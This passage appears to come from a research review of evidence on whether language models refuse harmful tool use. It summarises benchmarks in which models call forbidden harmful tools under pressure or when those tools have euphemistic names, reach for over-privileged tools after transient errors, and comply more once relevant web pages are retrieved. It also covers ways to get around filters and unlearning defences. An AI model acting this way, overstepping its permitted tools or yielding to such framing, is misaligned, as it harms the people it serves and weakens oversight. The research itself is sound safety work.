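These results show that recent models refuse many harmful tasks that involve tools. They are weaker evidence about whether refusals learned in text carry over to tool calls, because developers can train models directly on tool tasks like the ones in the test. Unless the refusals did carry over from text, a high score gives little reason to expect the model to refuse harmful tasks with a very different tool that somebody connects later.

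Coding tests come closest to testing a tool that supplies skill, but the model writes the program itself and can see its purpose. The harm is also fairly clear in requests involving patient records or a web page. In the toxicity case, the request does not make the harm clear, so a model whose refusals carried over perfectly could still make the tool call because it would not recognise the harm.

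## Whether models judge an unfamiliar tool by its effects or by its name

A model that can't do an unfamiliar tool's work itself has to decide whether to call it based mostly on the tool's name, a description somebody else wrote, and whatever the model can foresee about the result. The drug company could name its toxicity predictor "rank_by_lethality" or "sort_compounds" without changing what the program does. If the description is accurate, only a model that reacts to the wording should call the tool more readily under the second name.

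Experiments suggest that models consider a tool's effects to some extent, but that much of their caution depends on its name. Models also use tools that they say are forbidden, and predicting a call's consequences better has not reliably made them safer. Most of this evidence concerns tools that give models reach, though the largest study also simulates some that give them skill.

### A harmful tool that works and a safe one that fails

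Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) built *PropensityBench* to measure what models would do with dangerous abilities they lack. They gave the models simulated tools, each with a name and an accurate description of what it achieves and how. Calling a simulated tool has no effect outside the test, so researchers can run the test before anyone builds the real tool.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in four domains: biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (AI systems copying themselves, acquiring resources or evading oversight). Each scenario runs with each of six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks. Language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers removed those that human reviewers found incoherent.

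In every scenario, the model has a job that either of two tools could do. The safe tool needs information that the model must first collect with other tools, while the harmful one needs no inputs. The system prompt names the harmful tool, forbids its use and describes the damage it would cause. The scenarios test whether the model takes the harmful shortcut when nobody has asked it to do harm.

Every call to the safe tool returns an error, along with an explanation that the fault lies in the software behind the tool and not in the call. In each of 13 stages, the model has up to 12 turns to keep trying, do something else or give up. Each stage after the first begins with a message that adds pressure, for example about a deadline, lost revenue or plans to replace the model. Each of these 12 messages is more intense than the last, and the senders range from automated systems up to senior executives.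 The run ends when the model calls the harmful tool or completes all 13 stages, which can take 156 turns.

The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the model gives in:

PropensityScore = (scenarios in which the model calls the harmful tool at any point) / (all scenarios)

Sehwag and colleagues calculate this for each domain and average the four results. A model that first calls the harmful tool at the twelfth message counts the same as one that calls it immediately. A separate baseline score covers only the opening stage, before any pressure.

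### Results with alarming and harmless names

| Model | Alarming name, no pressure | Alarming name, full pressure | Harmless name, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
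| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all twelve models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

*PropensityScores for selected models, from Sehwag and colleagues. Lower is safer.*

Under full pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 79.0%, and o3 the lowest, 10.5%. Testing a model without pressure can be misleading. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the best baseline scores, 3.7%, but it called the harmful tool in more than three quarters of scenarios once the pressure messages began.

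The researchers then reran the scenarios with a harmless name for the harmful tool. In one cybersecurity scenario, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". In another example, from Scale AI's *PropensityBench* leaderboard, "use_fake_data" became "use_synthetic_data". The tool's function and the warning about its consequences stayed the same, and the system prompt still identified the renamed tool as unsafe to call. The average score rose to 64.2%, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

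The models that had seemed safest changed the most. o4-mini avoided the harmful tool in 84% of scenarios when the tool had the alarming name but in only 41% when it had the harmless one, so about half of the model's restraint depended on the name. For o3, the share was a third. A small change is not a sign of good judgment, since Gemini 2.0 Flash's score hardly moved only because it already used the harmful tool most of the time.

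The models understood the rules. When asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, they answered "no" more than 99% of the time, but this did not stop them from using the tools. Cartagena and Teixeira similarly found models making forbidden calls while refusing in writing. When models explained why they had used a harmful tool, they most often said that the task required it. Others cited the pressure or argued that the benefits outweighed the risks.

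The models' scores had almost no relation to their general ability. Across the twelve models, the correlation between score and rating on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers, had a magnitude of about 0.10. That explains about 1% of the variation in scores, and with so few models it could easily be due to chance. These results count against the judgment view, because nearly all the models understood the rule and often broke it anyway.

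Under full pressure and with alarming names, scores averaged 34% in biosecurity and 44% in chemical security, compared with 53% in self-proliferation and 56% in cybersecurity. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that developers may not have trained models to refuse self-proliferation, which would fit the gap view. The cybersecurity result fits that view less well, because refusal training commonly covers hacking. The researchers suggest that extensive training on code makes models better at finding and rationalising shortcuts in that domain. Harmless names raised the average in every domain by 14 to 20 percentage points, so models relied partly on names even in the domains where they were most careful.

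### Shallow judgment or an artificial test

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that safety training has produced "shallow alignment", in which models react to words that sound harmful instead of reasoning about consequences. Alternatively, the test may push models into behaviour they would rarely show in ordinary use.

The scores are probably too high. The safe route is permanently blocked, and a model that stops gets a stronger message. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the stages, which is arguably the right response when the only permitted tool is broken. It still scored 46.1%, because giving up did not end the run and a single later call counted as failure.

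A longer run also gives a model more chances to call the harmful tool. GPT-4o called it in 4.7% of scenarios at the opening stage. With the same chance at each of the 13 stages, regardless of pressure, it would score 1 − 0.953¹³, or about 46%, which matches its actual score. So the results don't show that pressure affected GPT-4o. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.0 Flash would score only 39%, about half its actual score, so the rising pressure or the repeated errors must have contributed. Running the test for the same length with neutral messages would show how much of each increase is due to pressure.

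PropensityBench also uses a dramatic setting. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a later benchmark of what agents tend to do, classes it as high-stakes because it uses simulated dangerous tools, and starts its own tests from an ordinary situation before adding pressure. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist at Anthropic who had no part in PropensityBench, told a journalist that models sometimes detect when someone is testing them. That could bias the scores in either direction, because a model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the test as a game without real consequences and behave worse.

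These objections mostly concern how high the scores are and explain much less of the effect of names. The errors, the messages and the length of the runs were the same under both names, so they don't explain why changing the name alone would nearly quadruple o4-mini's score. The effect also didn't depend entirely on pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 used harmful tools with harmless names at an average pressure level of 0.9, where level 0 is the opening stage, so at least some of those calls must have come before the first pressure message.

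A better objection is that a tool's name is informative. "Force privilege escalation" includes information about the method that "enable direct log access" omits, and a bland name might suggest that the developer considers the tool routine. A careful model could reasonably give this some weight. But the model already had an explanation of the method in the description and a warning in the system prompt that the tool was unsafe, so the name should have added very little.

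These models seem to have judged tools partly by their effects and partly by their names. o3 avoided the harmful tool in 60% of scenarios even when the tool had a harmless name and o3 had received twelve pressure messages, which would be hard to explain if it responded only to names. It is less certain that models judge tools that supply skill in the same way. The chemistry and biology scenarios come closest to testing this, but the log-access example involves access rather than skill, and no model had to operate a difficult tool or interpret its output.

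### Newer models and temporary failures

The twelve models in PropensityBench are all from 2025 or earlier, and Scale AI's leaderboard, last updated in November 2025, lists no others. The closest test of newer models is ToolPrivBench (Yang, Bu and colleagues, *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, 2026), which was designed to measure whether agents use more powerful tools than they need. It does not replicate PropensityBench, but it avoids the problem of permanently blocking the safe option.

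Each of its 544 scenarios offers three standard tools and three with more power than the task needs, and any of the six can complete the task. For instance, a model can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the company database, which bypasses the usual checks. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The model receives no pressure messages, and the default instructions don't forbid any tool. A run counts against the model if, within five turns, it uses a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

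Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, with Qwen3-8B highest at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. These newer models look much more careful than most of those in PropensityBench, but the tests differ too much to show how much of that is real improvement.

Even temporary failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. It turned to one in 13 more after trying one standard tool, and in another 35 after trying two. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues later ran the same scenarios on two small Qwen models, with and without the failures (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). When every tool worked, the models used a powerful tool in 8% and 6% of scenarios. With the failures, they turned to one too early in 57% and 63%.

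PropensityBench's broken safe tool therefore probably raises its scores a great deal. But services often fail in real deployments, so a model whose restraint lasts only until the first error message isn't very restrained. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. It completed only 20% of the tasks, but many employers would prefer that to an unnecessary change to the whole database.

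The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Parkinson and colleagues got results broadly similar to the original ones for the five large models they tested, but they measured 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, where Yang and colleagues had reported 55.9%.

### What models do with a better description

If models judge tools by their effects, clearer information about those effects should change what they do. Parkinson and colleagues tested this by adding a short note to every tool description in ToolPrivBench. The note gave the tool's privilege class (read, write or administer) and a "cost" from 1 to 10, so the note for a tool that could update every corporate directory might read "administer, cost 9/10". One sentence in the system prompt explained the notes, and nothing enforced them.

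| Model | Too-early use, no note | Too-early use, with note | Any use, no note | Any use, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 62.9% | 71.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 87.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

*Share of scenarios in which the model used a needlessly powerful tool, from Parkinson and colleagues. "Too early" means before it had tried every standard tool.*

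The privilege notes roughly halved too-early use in Qwen3.5-397B and reduced it by more than half in DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-5.2. Comparison notes in the same format, which gave each tool's typical response time, did not significantly reduce too-early use in any model and raised DeepSeek's rate to 30.7%. So the models were responding to what the privilege notes meant, not just to extra text in brackets. This is some of the better evidence that models can judge tools by their descriptions.

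But the notes usually changed only the order in which models tried the tools. Qwen3.5-397B stayed with the standard tools longer, then used a powerful one almost as often as before. DeepSeek used powerful tools more often. Models did better when the system prompt also told them to use the least powerful tool that would do the job and to retry before switching to a more powerful one. With both the notes and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8% originally, so it apparently needed to be told that the difference in power mattered.

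The form of the note also mattered. In 100 scenarios with two small Qwen models, a cost rating of low, medium or high reduced premature use of the tool by 16 and 23 percentage points. A sentence describing the tool's effect reduced it by 6 points in one model and raised it by 5 in the other, but both changes are within the margin of error of about 9 points. Both models did better with the rating, in which someone else had already done the reasoning, whereas a model that reasons from effects should benefit most from a description of them.

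A tool's description can also mislead a model. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often, even though the tool itself hadn't changed. Anyone who can write the description can therefore influence the model's choice. Parkinson and colleagues recommend taking privilege labels from a source that nobody can alter through the model's input, and still enforcing limits outside the model, which supports the system view.

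### Whether foresight makes models safer

Even an accurate description of a tool may not cover what a call will lead to in a particular situation. A model could try to predict that before acting, either by itself or with a world model, which predicts how an action will change the model's surroundings. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents could consult a world model at any time, but many tended not to, even when it would have helped. GPT and Qwen models often did without it, while Llama models used it more readily.

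*SafePred* (2026) describes a system that predicts the short-term and long-term risks of each action before the action runs, instead of leaving that prediction to the agent. If the risks look too high, the system warns the agent and asks for a different action.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, on digital office work and simulated household tasks, which involve reach more than skill. The models worked first without predictions, then with predictions they could request, and finally with a check that blocked any action predicted to be too risky. In the main experiment, the same model chose the actions and made the predictions.

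Optional predictions did not reliably help. In the office tasks, two of the four models followed the safety rules slightly better and two slightly worse. The models requested a prediction in 25% to 47% of these tasks. They then changed their planned action in about nine out of ten of the cases counted, but safety improved in at most 20%. In the household tasks, they requested predictions even less often, and GPT-5.6-Terra never did.

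Enforced checks worked better in the office tasks, where they raised all four models' scores for following the rules by 3 to 10 points out of 100. In the household tasks, the share that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33%, but the other three models' results ranged from slightly to clearly worse. The checks also used about six times as much text per office task.

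Some of the benefit had little to do with foresight. Zhao and colleagues kept the enforced checks for Qwen3.5-27B but tampered with the predictions.

| What Qwen3.5-27B received | Following safety rules | Completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions or checks | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a test run of the action | 84.7 | 78.3 |

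*Scores out of 100 on office tasks, from Zhao and colleagues. The irrelevant-text row is calculated from the differences they report.*

Reversed predictions gave the best safety score, probably because an agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules. Irrelevant text also gave a better safety score than real predictions, though the model finished fewer tasks. For the last row, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and told the model what happened. More surprisingly, this made the model no safer than when it relied on its own guesses. Each test run covered only one action, so it could miss harm from a later step or from several actions together.

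Predictions may even reduce a model's caution. In one office task, the model received a prediction of zero risk and went ahead without checking further. This matters because the seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested as predictors often missed risky actions, especially several steps ahead. Their overall accuracy could still be fairly high because most actions in the test were harmless.

In PropensityBench, the models hardly needed foresight, since the system prompt had already described the damage, and they often made the harmful call anyway.

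## What happens when a tool supplies knowledge the weights lack

Developers sometimes keep a hazardous subject out of a model's training, but a search tool or a database can supply the same material as text. Experiments show that models can use supplied text about a subject they never learned. It is harder to tell whether they use it responsibly, because most tests of responsible behaviour involve models that already knew something about the subject. All of this evidence concerns tools that supply knowledge rather than skill.

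### Models that never learned the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage.

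The researchers then tested the models closed-book, without any supporting text, on questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark, so the researchers used two harder versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare them.

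On the first version, accuracy fell from 43% without filtering to 35% with the strictest filter. On the second, it fell from 36% to 24%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The average score on tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

A model can fail a test even when its weights contain the knowledge, as the password-locked models showed. So O'Brien and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific text about biological threats. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. If the knowledge had only been hidden, fine-tuning should have recovered it much sooner.

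For the open-book test, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Filtering had therefore removed the facts but not the ability to read about them. Search results also arrive as text, so a search tool could undo much of the protection. But the test was easy, because the model only had to find the answer in a short passage. The result doesn't show that a filtered model could combine ten papers into a plan or notice an error in one of them. It is also not evidence about judgment, because these models had no refusal training and lacked the usual training in following instructions.

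O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can use a search tool through a model could also use it directly, so the model may add little. That seems right for their questions, which a non-expert could answer from the abstract. The argument is less convincing for texts that only a specialist can follow, since the user might need the model to explain them.

They also see an advantage in filtering for companies that keep their weights private. A company could leave a sensitive subject out of the weights and store it in a database. It could then give every user the same model but connect the database only for users it trusts. The system view recommends this kind of control, and filtering makes it more effective because the model can't answer from memory when the database is disconnected.

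### Disrupting what the model reads

A second defence, called circuit-breaking, did prevent the models from using supplied text. It trains small additions to the weights at several layers to keep the activations from harmless text the same and to make those from hazardous text orthogonal to the original ones, so that the old and new patterns don't overlap. Later layers then don't receive the information they would need to answer.

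Filtering affects only what a model learns in training, so a passage in the prompt can supply the missing knowledge. Circuit-breaking also disrupts the model's processing of the passage, because the passage goes through the same layers as the question. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit-breaking to their filtered models, the models resisted answering the open-book questions even though the prompt contained the answers.

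Further training can undo circuit-breaking. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly made it ineffective in models without filtering. The same fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

The two defences together protected the models against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but none of the models resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. This is probably because fine-tuning repairs the model's ability to read about the subject, and the text then provides the facts. The attacker needs access to the weights, so the problem mainly affects models that anyone can download.

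Neither defence works by improving the model's judgment. Circuit-breaking makes a model bad at processing a dangerous subject, regardless of who is asking or why, rather than training it to recognise and decline dangerous requests.

### How missing knowledge can return

A year before this experiment, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argued that removing knowledge from the weights can't control what a model does. Their subject was unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Exact unlearning, the ideal version, gives the same result as training the model again without the relevant data. They argue that even exact unlearning isn't enough, because a model can also learn from its prompt:

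M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

Given the right prompt, a model that has unlearned some knowledge gives roughly the same answers to questions about that knowledge as the original model.

In one of their examples, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer then removes the concept of a tiger from the model. The model still knows what cats and stripes are, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the ideas of "big" and "striped", but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

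The paper contains no experiments, but the open-book results support its argument in a simple case. How far the argument extends depends on how much information the prompt has to supply. One sentence is enough to explain what a tiger is because the model already has the concepts needed to understand it. A technical field might take many documents, and the model would have to work out how they fit together. Reading would not be enough to replace the drug company's toxicity predictor, because a web page could give the model the toxicity of particular molecules but not the program's ability to assess new ones.

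Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They also consider teaching the model that some knowledge is off limits, which would rely on its trained judgment. They doubt this would be enough, because the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses. A refusal might also help malicious users by confirming that they were on the right track.

Real unlearning methods often do more damage than the ideal version would. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) used six methods to remove some of the facts that two models had learned about invented authors, then asked the models about the removed facts with and without a passage that contained the answer. In the smaller model, all six methods made the answers between 15.5% and 100% worse even when the passage was there.

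The researchers also developed a fix and tested it on three of the methods. NPO trains the model to make its original answers less likely, UNDIAL trains it towards altered answers, and RMU pushes the activations for the unwanted text towards a random pattern.

| Unlearning method | No passage | With passage | No passage, after the fix | With passage, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
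| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

*Quality of answers about the removed facts, from 0 to 1, for Gemma-2B, from Peng and colleagues.*

RMU removed the facts best, but it also left the model unable to use the passage. In one example, the prompt stated where an author grew up, but the model responded to a question about it with meaningless repeated fragments.

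The fix adds a penalty during unlearning whenever the model, given the passage, answers differently from the original model. For a question q and a passage c, the penalty is

KL( p_new(· | q, c) ‖ p_original(· | q, c) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With this penalty, the RMU model used the passage almost perfectly but still couldn't recall the facts when the passage was missing. So a model can forget a fact and still use it when it appears in a passage, at least for simple facts about fictional people.

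Peng and colleagues treat the inability to use supplied text as a defect because they are considering private or copyrighted material that a user may legitimately supply again. Circuit-breaking is meant to produce this same inability for hazardous subjects, but the drawback remains, since the model also can't help a legitimate researcher who supplies a paper and asks about it.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

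The judgment view holds only if a model can recognise a request it should decline, even when it doesn't know the subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a simple form of this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. For one, they removed whole medical documents from the training data. For two others, they filtered individual tokens. With loss masking, the model could read medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. With token removal, a placeholder replaced each medical token. Token removal had the largest effect. A model trained on unfiltered data would have needed less than 1/7,000 of the computation to match the resulting model's performance on medical text.

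The researchers then trained these models to respond to consumer health questions with a one-sentence refusal and to answer ordinary requests as usual. On new health questions, the model with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. This raises a concern about the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents, although its models were larger and lacked knowledge of a different subject.

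A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know, perhaps without understanding what is wrong with them. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learns to separate words it trained on from words it didn't. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but in the filtered models they did poorly at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

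This resembles the caution Millidge describes, in which a system assumes an outcome is bad unless it knows the outcome is good. Such caution works well if the developer wants the model to avoid an entire subject, but it is much less useful if the model has to distinguish between requests within that subject. The drug company's chemists, for example, use the same technical vocabulary as the user who wants the ten most poisonous molecules.

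Filtering may also fail for harms that don't have their own vocabulary. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford explain that toxic remarks consist mostly of words the model has seen in other contexts, so it can't recognise the remarks by their unfamiliar words. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise facts from a small set of documents but not for propensities, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, developers who want a model to have good judgment about chemistry might do better to filter out the technical details and keep the text about how and why people misuse chemicals.

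The refusal test used questions without any supplied text. If a search tool gave one of these models a medical article, the unfamiliar words might still trigger refusals, which would support relying on refusal training when a tool supplies new knowledge. Or the article might make the question look like an ordinary request for a summary, and the model might answer it, which would support the gap view.

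### Safety scores with and without retrieval

Supplied text can also change how models behave when they already know the subject and have had refusal training. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with and without retrieval (fetching outside text for the model to use). It also tested versions of the four open models modified to suppress refusals. Another language model rated the safety of each response from 1 to 5.

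| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web search | Refusals suppressed, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.82 | 3.78 | 3.75 | 2.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.71 | 4.29 | 4.18 | 3.56 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.44 | 4.01 | 3.79 | 2.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.16 | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.59 | 4.10 | 4.06 | not tested |

*Average safety scores on one of two benchmarks of harmful requests, from Yu and colleagues. Higher is safer.*

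Retrieval lowered the score of every model. Models also refused less often on this benchmark. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 90% to 62% when it could search Wikipedia. On the other benchmark of harmful requests, safety scores mostly changed less. GPT-4o-mini's score, for example, fell only from 4.93 to 4.76 with Wikipedia.

Yu and colleagues go further and claim that models with retrieval are often less safe than models with their refusals suppressed. Their scores for harmful requests mostly contradict this. Only Mistral did worse with web search than with its refusals suppressed, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The claim does hold for several models in the paper's tests of social bias.

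They also conclude that safety instructions don't solve the problem, though the results vary a lot. In one web-search setup, instructions to consider ethics raised Llama's score from 4.18 to 4.67, close to its score without retrieval. In another, similar instructions lowered Qwen's score from 3.75 to 3.60, a change too small to mean much.

The amount of retrieved text seems to matter surprisingly little. For Llama, a single Wikipedia document caused most of the decline in safety, and allowing up to ten documents in each of four rounds of searching made it only slightly worse. More accurate searches didn't reduce safety either, and sometimes improved it a little. If models became less safe because they were learning harmful facts from the documents, more documents and better searches should have done more damage.

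Yu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Retrieved text may lead the model to treat its task as summarising sources rather than deciding whether to help, or the agent's instructions to search and then answer may compete with its safety training. The experiment can't separate them, because adding retrieval changed both the text and the instructions. On harmless prompts, retrieval didn't significantly change the safety score.

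### Pages that argue against the request

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), by the same researchers as *Before Retrieval Begins*, reports a more controlled experiment. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and rated each page on a scale from opposing the harmful act to directly enabling it. Eight open models received each request either alone or with a page. The prompt gave the page's address and told the model to read it, which left the model little choice about whether to retrieve it. GPT-4o rated the harm in each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

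| What the model received | Average harm |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| The request with a relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| An instruction to fetch a relevant page and carry out the request | 2.66 |
| An instruction to fetch the page, then the request in the next turn | 2.44 |
| Fetch and request together, page opposes the act | 2.25 |
| Fetch and request together, page enables the act | 2.91 |
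| Fetch and request together, page on an unrelated topic | 1.72 |

*Averages over eight models, from Nawal and colleagues.*

Even pages that opposed the harmful act, such as those with warnings and counterarguments, raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, which the paper reports as a 25% increase. The difference of 0.45 points is easier to interpret, because the percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. Opposing pages raised the score in seven of the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable in five.

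This counts against the version of the judgment view in which better information improves a model's judgment. A person who had just read a warning would presumably be less inclined to help. The result also counts against a simple version of the gap view, in which any unusual tool output weakens refusals. Pages on unrelated topics caused no increase, even though the model fetched them in the same way. The page's relevance seems to matter more than the use of a tool. This might also explain the results of Yu and colleagues, whose agents searched for text related to each request.

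The models were also less likely to refuse when they fetched the page and carried out the request in the same turn. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias and suggest that a model is less likely to refuse once it has acted on a harmful request. Separating the two steps lowered the average from 2.66 to 2.44, with a reduction in seven of the eight models.

The reduction seems to depend mainly on whether the model fetches the page before or after it sees the harmful request. The extra turn could also matter by giving the model another chance to refuse, so the researchers tested a version that added a harmless turn first but kept the fetch and the request together. This produced only about 35% of the reduction. Adding further harmless exchanges between the fetch and the request made little difference.

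The paper summarises the increase in harm with a simple formula:

ΔH = α + βB + γs

ΔH is the increase over the score for the request alone, and α is the effect of having a relevant page at all. B is 1 if the fetch and the request come together and 0 if they come separately. s runs from 0 for a page that opposes the act to 1 for a page that enables it. From the averages in the table, β is 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22 and γ is 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. An opposing page fetched together with the request adds 0.45, so α is about 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23. These figures are approximate, because most of the effect of a page's stance comes between the most strongly opposing pages and the next group. The pages also differed in length, source and other respects.

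Both effects are generally smaller in models from large companies. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, though two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61. Separating the fetch from the request made five of the six large-company models safer, but it made the sixth, DeepSeek-V3, more harmful by 0.37 points.

### Where the harmful content came from

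Much of the harmful content came from the model's weights, so the experiment shows less about supplied knowledge than it may seem to. Nawal and colleagues found that when a model read an opposing page and gave a harmful response, the page often didn't contain the harmful details. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a threatening message, then complied in full after reading a page of emergency advice that covered only evacuation and reporting. When the researchers masked words specific to the harmful subject but kept the page's opposing stance, the models went back to refusing.

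Their explanation is that reading about a subject activates related knowledge in the weights, regardless of what the page recommends. If so, the page elicited knowledge the model already had, and the tool supplied little or none of the competence. The results are good evidence that relevant text can weaken refusals, but they don't show how a model handles knowledge its weights lack.

An opposing page should do less harm to a model that never learned the subject, because the weights contain little knowledge for it to bring out. A page that explained how to carry out the act could still be dangerous, since the open-book results suggest that the model could use it. Researchers could test both predictions on the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. They would need to give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same instruction and refusal training, then supply each with opposing, enabling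 and unrelated pages. If only the enabling pages raised harm in the filtered model, that would suggest the harm came from information in the pages rather than from knowledge they brought out of the weights.

The finding about commitment may apply more directly to the toxicity predictor, though none of these studies tested such a tool. Once a model has run the user's file through the predictor, it has acted on the request and may be less likely to withhold the results. This is another reason for the model to ask about the purpose before it runs the predictor.

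Filters outside the model helped, but had trouble recognising dangerous text. Nawal and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a model that flags unsafe content, on the web pages alone. It flagged 39% of the pages that directly enabled a harmful act and 19% of those that opposed one. Given the harmful request as well as the page, it flagged 86% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages, it flagged only 35%. Some of those pages contained only warnings, so letting them through was not always a mistake. Still, a user who hides a harmful purpose behind a request for a summary could get past this filter much of the time.

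## Specialist models operated by an agent, and what the agent's refusal prevents

A specialist model does skilled work and returns the result, whereas a web page gives a language model information that it then has to use itself. The best evidence so far about tools that supply skill comes from protein design, where a language model typically plans the work and operates the tools, while specialist software generates or assesses the proteins. The language model contributes a good deal, so its refusal could prevent a good deal of harm, but how much it actually prevents depends on the user's alternatives.

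### The division of labour

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Scientists often have a shape in mind and need a chain that will fold into it. ProteinMPNN, a specialist model trained on known proteins, proposes chains for a given shape. AlphaFold does the reverse and predicts the shape from the chain. Neither model decides what to design or whether a result is good enough. An agent can make those decisions, choose the tools, prepare their input and interpret their output.

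An agent relies on its language model's existing knowledge to choose tools and interpret their results. *AI for Biologists* uses the term "knowledge boundary" for the range of inputs, tasks and conditions over which a specialist model is reliable. For example, the protein model ESM2 can't assess a change to a DNA sequence, because it recognises only amino acids. Other limits are harder to spot, since a specialist model can do well on a test by using a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Without knowledge of a tool's limits, an agent may report a worthless prediction as sound.

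Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) built a benign example of such an agent in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*. It operates Rosetta, a suite of programs that uses physics to estimate how stable a molecule will be. Rosetta does the job of a specialist model here, although it is not a trained model. It can also handle amino acids outside the usual 20, for which specialist models have little training data. But people need a lot of expertise to use it, including knowledge of its unusual scripting language.

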